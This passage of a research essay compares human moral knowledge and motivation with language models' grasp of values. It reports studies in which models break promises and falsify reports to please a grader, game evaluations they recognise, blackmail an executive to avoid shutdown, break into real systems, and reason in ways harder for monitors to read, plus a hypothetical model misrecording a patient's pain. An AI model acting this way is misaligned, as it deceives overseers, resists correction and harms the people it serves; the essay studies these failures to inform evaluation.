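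By contrast, an earlier study by the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic patients had trouble telling moral rules from conventions. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* (2022) describes this finding as influential. Most people think that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. Oddly, Blair's patients tended to treat breaches of convention as wrong too, whatever the authorities said. Blair suspected that they were trying to show how well they had learned society's rules, perhaps because they hoped to be released.

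Aharoni and colleagues (2012) changed the test so that prisoners could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong only because of a convention, and asked them to sort the list. Prisoners with high total scores for psychopathy sorted the acts about as well as the others.

*Psychopaths and blame* argues that the new instructions also made the task easier. Suppose a prisoner is sure about only three of the moral acts on a list of ten. Once he knows that there are five of each kind, he can add the two that people seem to make the most fuss about. The article reports that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, and suggests that clever people can pick up the distinction from how others talk. Blind people learn the difference between "glance" and "stare" in a similar way.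 Prisoners who scored high specifically on the emotional part of the checklist did somewhat worse, as we would expect if feeling helps with the cases that talk leaves unclear.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) suggests that lacking a feeling may affect some moral judgements more than others. The researchers thought that ordinary dilemmas mainly test abstract principles, which a person can apply by reasoning about words. They asked members of the public separately about hurting people and about frightening them. Psychopathic traits made little difference to judgements about physical harm, but people with more of these traits were more likely to find it acceptable to frighten someone. People learn a rule against hitting, but judging whether a remark would be a joke or a threat depends more on imagining how the listener would feel, and someone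 who is rarely afraid may be bad at that.

A person who says that frightening people is acceptable may still know that others disagree. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an online study that tried to separate people's own moral judgments from their knowledge of society's, by asking some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differed from others on both questions. If so, they seem to know most, but not all, of what other people know about right and wrong, and to care less about it, which makes "they know but don't care" too simple a description.

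### How far knowing and caring come apart

People with insensitivity to pain know what hurts even though they don't feel pain normally themselves. They can often recognise when someone is hurt, and those with enough sympathy want to help. They have more trouble applying their knowledge when they must judge an unfamiliar injury without seeing the injured person's face.

Psychopathy only partly separates value knowledge from value motivation, because the knowledge has gaps and the motivation varies from person to person. The evidence about value application is mixed. Psychopathic offenders did well on the dilemmas and the sorting task, but such tests use simple cases whose wording makes clear who would suffer, which is seldom clear in real cases.

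The evidence for these conclusions is modest. Congenital insensitivity to pain is so rare that 13 patients is a relatively large sample, but a sample that small can reliably detect only large differences. Studies of prisoners include many people with unusual histories of violence, drugs and poor schooling, any of which could affect their answers. Studies of the public avoid this problem but include few people who would reach Hare's threshold for psychopathy.

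Everyone in these studies had some feelings. People with psychopathic traits get angry and bored, enjoy winning and object to being cheated. They also grew up among parents, teachers and other children who praised them, punished them and hit back. A man who feels no guilt about hitting someone has probably been hit himself and knows he didn't like it.

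## What a model's fluency about human values does and does not show

A language model has never been hit, praised or left out of a game, but it has been trained on what many people wrote about all three. When asked why cruelty is wrong, it will usually give a good answer. That answer is fair evidence that the model knows human values, weaker evidence that it can apply them, and hardly any evidence that it is motivated by them.

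Some of the models in the studies below, such as OpenAI's o3, can take in images, so they didn't learn from text alone. But no model has a body that can be hurt, so what models have learned about pain and fear comes from people's accounts and pictures.

### How well models predict moral judgements

Researchers first treated morality as a prediction task, in which a model reads about an action and predicts whether people would approve of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements. Most of these came from educated Americans who do small paid tasks online, so even a perfect score would have shown mainly that the model could predict what such people think.

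The Moral Machine study reached many more people, asking website visitors from about 230 countries and territories whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Large language models closely match the average answers, but where people lean toward one choice, the models make that choice nearly every time.

Correlation, a common measure of agreement, would miss this. Suppose 55%, 60% and 70% of people would swerve in three different cases, and a model answers "swerve" 90%, 93% and 99% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the model's figures rise exactly in step with people's. Yet the model makes the first case look settled when people are split almost evenly. Its answers correctly show the majority's view in all three cases but greatly understate how many people would object.

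Models' answers also vary with the language of the question. They agree well with speakers of some languages and poorly with speakers of others, and they shift further if the user rewords the case or asks the model to play a character.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys on topics such as sex before marriage. The models made countries look more alike and more permissive than they are, in line with the liberal views common in rich Western countries. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did models trained on many languages. But the models included GPT-2, from 2019, so the study is a poor guide to the size of the error in current models.

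We might expect this error from learning through text. Some societies write far more than others, and people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, just as they seldom mention that elephants are grey. More text from underrepresented societies would probably reduce the error, but adding a camera or a sense of touch probably wouldn't.

Models do very well with the values of the cultures they have learned most about. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which people rated models' moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. It also describes work showing that a simple formula, applied to a model's internal numbers, can often identify which moral "foundations" a text involves. These are the few categories, such as care, fairness and loyalty, into which psychologists sort moral concerns. The model has evidently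 learned to distinguish them, but this doesn't show that it uses those distinctions when it generates text.

### Cases that don't announce what matters

Many tests of moral judgement make the task easy by including only the details that matter. A reader who sees "he lied to his dying mother to get the house" knows exactly what to disapprove of. In ordinary life, people have to notice the lie among remarks about the weather and the plumbing.

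In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) scored models' answers to moral scenarios on whether they identified the morally relevant features, weighed them sensibly, gave reasons, reached a coherent judgement and recognised when more information was needed. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them, which the paper calls a striking reversal of the earlier experiment. This is one of the best pieces of evidence that a model's knowledge of values can exceed its ability to apply them, though the models tested date from early 2025.

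Changing the questions can have a similar effect. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) mentions an ethics test that generates new questions, on which models did much worse than people had expected from the models' results on fixed tests. A model may have seen a well-known dilemma many times in training, along with common opinions about it. Something like this happened with the altered logic puzzles, where models repeated the reasoning for the familiar version.

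*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to evaluate moral competence in language models. It starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of the language on a particular occasion. The paper defines moral performance as producing acceptable answers and moral competence as producing them for morally appropriate reasons.

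They identify three obstacles to measuring competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describe.

- The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it. Keller's critics had the same worry about her descriptions of sunsets.
- Moral multidimensionality means that a good judgement depends on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, while other details should make no difference.
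- Pluralism means that one model can answer from several incompatible moral points of view, so a tester may not know which of them, if any, will govern its behaviour.

The proposal is useful because it has testers look at the pattern of a model's answers across many cases. For example, changing the patient's age may reasonably change a medical decision, while changing the font of the question should not. A model whose answers change with the font has a problem even if each answer sounds wise. But it is hard to test whether even people answer for the right reasons, and a sufficiently good imitation would also produce the right pattern.

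Some researchers test whether a model's value choices are consistent, rather than whether they agree with people's. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above kindness, it should also put honesty above kindness. If it puts kindness above honesty instead, its choices form a cycle and no single ranking can describe them.

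One such set of choices shows very little. Three choices between two options can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and only two of these are circular, so a model that chose at random would pass 75% of the time. On ten separate sets of values, it would pass them all only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of the time. Passing all ten would then be good evidence that the model ranks values in a stable way, but not that the ranking is good, since a ruthless person can be perfectly consistent. Failing could also be reasonable if the cases differed, because most of us put honesty above kindness in court and do the reverse at a funeral.

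### Saying one thing and doing another

*Tracing Moral Foundations* mentions work on "moral hypocrisy", where models can endorse a principle and then contradict it when judging a particular case. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between values and conduct. The researchers wrote 4,941 scenarios from human life. For each one, they had models state the values that mattered, reason about them, and then write what they would say to the people involved. The dialogue often failed to match the stated values, even after explicit reasoning. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved it more than trying to correct the reasoning beforehand.

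This doesn't yet show that the models lacked motivation. People who value patience also snap at their children, and *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) criticises earlier work on this gap for not measuring how large it is in people. Its own experiment used a game about attacking guarded targets, in which a model without fine-tuning almost always attacked the target it had just rated most likely to be guarded. Fine-tuning on a small sample of human players' answers cut this by more than half. The model had no apparent motive to lose, so it had probably failed to connect its rating to its choice of target.

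*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an even simpler example. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, had to find its way through a grid with walls. In three of the failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction anyway. Bumping into the wall served no apparent purpose. A model can presumably break a promise in the same way, so a broken promise is not enough to show that something else mattered more to the model.

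Researchers can test what drives a model's behaviour by changing what the model stands to gain and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model.

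Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then took a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can't finish its task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
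|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Anyone who saw only those runs would have called it honest. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit, so it had not overlooked the promise. Random lapses, such as walking into walls, would not have so closely matched what the grader supposedly rewarded.

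The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes the same pattern in a test about falsifying reports. It also describes tests with harmless preferences, such as users wanting one style of code and the grader another. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, while its preferences between authorities other than the grader changed much less.

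The researchers had a good reason to use invented documents instead of just telling the model what the grader wanted. In some trials where they just told it, a model identified the test and chose the user's preference because it predicted that graders would reward that choice. Such a model has learned a lot about human values, and it uses what it has learned to look good to graders.

These versions of o3 were trained for capability, without safety training, so the results aren't evidence of how the released o3 behaved. But they show that a model can correctly describe what its developers want and still do something else to raise its score.

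### Ethical training that carries over

Safety training can change such behaviour, but how far the change extends depends on the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, the model handles a company's email. The emails show that an executive called Kyle plans to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. One wrote that this "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that its assigned goal was too important to give up. It had the relevant knowledge about values and had applied it correctly to the case.

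The researchers tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three such tests.

| What the model trained on | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A much larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a *person* with an ethical problem | About 1% |

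The result for the advice conversations is surprising because they contained no AI in danger of being shut down, and the set was about a twenty-eighth of the size of the large set of dilemmas. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader check of its behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test mostly improved results on the test itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

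Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about those principles, which Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one set of experiments, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. The right training can evidently improve both a model's knowledge of values and its motivation to act on them, although it could have done so without one causing the other.

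There were signs that the training hadn't fully worked. The models gave somewhat different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", as if they had learned Claude's views without fully adopting them. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for reward, so their success doesn't count against Højmark's result.

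*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which one kind of training carried over and another largely didn't. But it suggests that the advice conversations were an exception, and that developers can't yet predict which training will carry over.

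Events outside the laboratory support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company attributes them partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had used their techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the techniques apparently reduce such behaviour but do not eliminate it.

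### The dispute over knowing and caring

Before fluent language models existed, people who worried about AI told stories about machines that grant wishes badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who wishes for her to be far from its centre. A genie throws her out of the building, because the man didn't specify that he wanted her alive and unhurt. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron.

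GPT-4 would not make these mistakes if someone asked it for advice. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that this is a reason for MIRI's researchers to think the alignment problem is easier than they once did. Barnett divides the problem into two tasks, specifying what people value in a form that can rate any outcome, and getting an AI to pursue it. He thinks MIRI treated both as hard, and that GPT-4 came close to solving the first, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcome.

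Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had always thought the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences. He meant the burning building to show how much detail those preferences would need, and so how easily developers could get them wrong. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, accepted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early, but he saw no clear way this would help people control a superintelligence.

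One reply is that access to an ordinary person's judgement would not make a powerful AI safe. A programmer could always have written a short program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good, but nobody thinks that would have been enough.

The comparison is a good answer to the idea that access to a judge is enough, but it understates what Barnett describes. A model can judge millions of cases cheaply, and developers can use its judgements to train other models. In Kutasov's most effective training step, Claude rewrote its own advice to fit a document, which required understanding the document well. Telephone access to a judge could not have provided this at the scale of the experiment.

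Using a model as the judge creates its own difficulty, though, because a strong search for plans it approves makes its rare mistakes likely to turn up. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. It will almost certainly catch a single harmful plan proposed by another AI, but if that AI searches through 100,000 harmful plans for ones the judge approves, it should find about ten. The mistakes will tend to be in strange cases, where the model is worst at applying values. So even people who agree that models know human values well can disagree about how much protection this gives.

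Another commenter asked how anybody knows that a model only predicts our preferences and doesn't share them. There was little evidence to answer this in 2023, but Højmark's method now gives a partial answer. A model that cared about honesty itself should keep its promises whatever the grader rewards. By this standard, the late version of o3 cared less about honesty than about the grader's approval. The method measures what guides behaviour in particular situations, and doesn't settle whether "care" is the right word for anything in the model.

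Some of Barnett's supporters thought fluent language would help with safety by making models reason in words people could read. That was reasonable, and for several years the approach worked fairly well. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

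The two sides also mean different things by human values. Barnett means roughly what people say they value when asked. Yudkowsky has often meant what people would want if they knew more and thought about it for longer, and no survey can check whether a model knows that. Barnett regards Yudkowsky's standard as an ideal, not a minimum for avoiding disaster.

Barnett seems right that MIRI's stories led many readers to expect machines that would misunderstand simple requests, and Yudkowsky seems right that this was not his main fear. On the question that matters now, the evidence from 2026 favours the reply more than the original argument, because models that know very well what people want have still acted against it. This needn't mean that current models are bad. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most of them "pretty well aligned" but remains very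 worried about future ones.

### A patient in pain

A medical case shows how the three kinds of failure differ. An old man is in hospital two days after a hip operation. Parkinson's disease has stiffened his face, so he hardly grimaces. He has told a nurse that he wants to be awake when his daughter visits at four. A language model reads the nurses' notes, advises on pain relief, calls a doctor when necessary and records the result. The nurse writes, "Please make sure he's comfortable."

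| What fails | What the model does | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Value knowledge | Recommends the strongest safe relief, assuming every patient would choose sleep over some pain | Ask what patients want in such cases and compare its answers with theirs |
| Value application | Takes "lying quietly" in the notes to mean that he is comfortable | Give it pairs of notes that differ in one important detail |
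| Value motivation | Works out that he is in pain but records him as comfortable, which closes the request | Change what it expects its score to reward and keep the patient the same |

If the model lacks the knowledge, it will give the wrong answer even to a plain question. The testers should ask patients from several countries the same question and compare the distribution of their answers with the model's. If 60% of patients would rather stay awake and the model says everyone would, it will serve the other 40% badly.

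A model could correctly explain that Parkinson's disease can hide pain and that a quiet patient may be suffering, yet fail to apply this to a particular patient. Testers could check for this failure with notes on a Parkinson's patient that don't mention pain. The notes record that he ate half his lunch, the window is stuck, he is lying quietly, and he gripped the rail when a nurse tried to turn him. The testers could then remove the grip on the rail from one copy and the stuck window from another. The model's concern should fall when the grip is removed and stay the same when the window is.

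To test motivation, the testers could train two copies of the model on different accounts of how the hospital scores its work, as Højmark did. In the first account, the score depends on closing requests quickly, and in the second, it depends on keeping accurate records. If the copies falsely record the patient as comfortable in 12% and 11% of runs, the score has little to do with the errors, and the model probably has trouble reading the notes or acting on what it has read. If the figures are 60% and 8%, the model can recognise the patient's pain and usually ignores it when doing so raises the score.

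The same action can come from any of these failures. Suppose the model recommends so much sedation that the man sleeps through his daughter's visit and stops complaining. The model may lack the information that people value being awake, may have missed the line about the daughter, or may be optimizing for fewer complaints. Its explanation wouldn't show which failure occurred, because a fluent model can produce a sympathetic explanation in every case.

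A good result on such tests would still need careful interpretation. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. So the ward's notes would have to look like real ones, including the spelling mistakes.

### Where missing feelings and senses matter

The model's failure to notice the grip on the rail could have two sensory causes. It can't see or touch the patient, so it depends on what the nurse chose to write down. A camera or a pressure sensor in the mattress might fix that. The model has also never been in pain, and no sensor would change this. A nurse who has had a bad hip may see a man grip a rail and feel at once how much it must hurt.

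People who have never felt pain judged injuries well from descriptions but underrated filmed injuries when the victim didn't react, which gives some idea of how much first-hand experience matters. A model will probably judge pain best when someone has already described it in words, and worst when nobody has and the signs are slight. It should also have more trouble than these people, because they have felt fear, nausea and exhaustion, while the model has only been trained on text about them.

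Similar errors seem plausible wherever a good judgement depends on how strong a feeling is and people rarely write about it. Examples include how tightly a carer may hold a confused woman's arm, whether a joke about her driving is funny or frightening, and whether an hour on a cold trolley is worse than a second injection. People can often answer such questions by imagining themselves in the situation, but a model has to infer the answers from descriptions, and how well it does may depend on whether anyone has described something close enough.

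Much of the evidence in this area, however, does not concern missing senses. The late version of o3 kept its promise when it expected to gain from honesty, so never having been let down by a friend does not explain why it broke its promise elsewhere. Having a body would not correct a model's view of what Nigerians or Indonesians think about marriage. Blind people understand fairness and promises as well as anyone, so there is no reason to attribute a model's mistakes about them to a lack of sight.

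The role of feeling in motivation is harder to judge. Evidence from people with psychopathic traits suggests that humans who feel little guilt or sympathy are less likely to act on what they know. A model without feelings need not be like them, because they have strong wishes of their own that guilt would normally hold back, whereas a model's tendencies come from its training. Kutasov's team reduced misbehaviour across their three tests from 22% of runs to about 1% by training on a few million tokens of good advice, without needing to settle whether the model feels anything. Højmark's results show that other training can push a model the other way, again without any change in its senses.

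Researchers could test the effect of never having felt pain more directly by giving the same written cases to a model, to people born unable to feel pain, and to people who can feel it. Mistakes that the model shared only with the people who can't feel pain would probably come from never having felt it. Mistakes that only the model made would need another explanation, such as its training text or its trouble picking out what matters.
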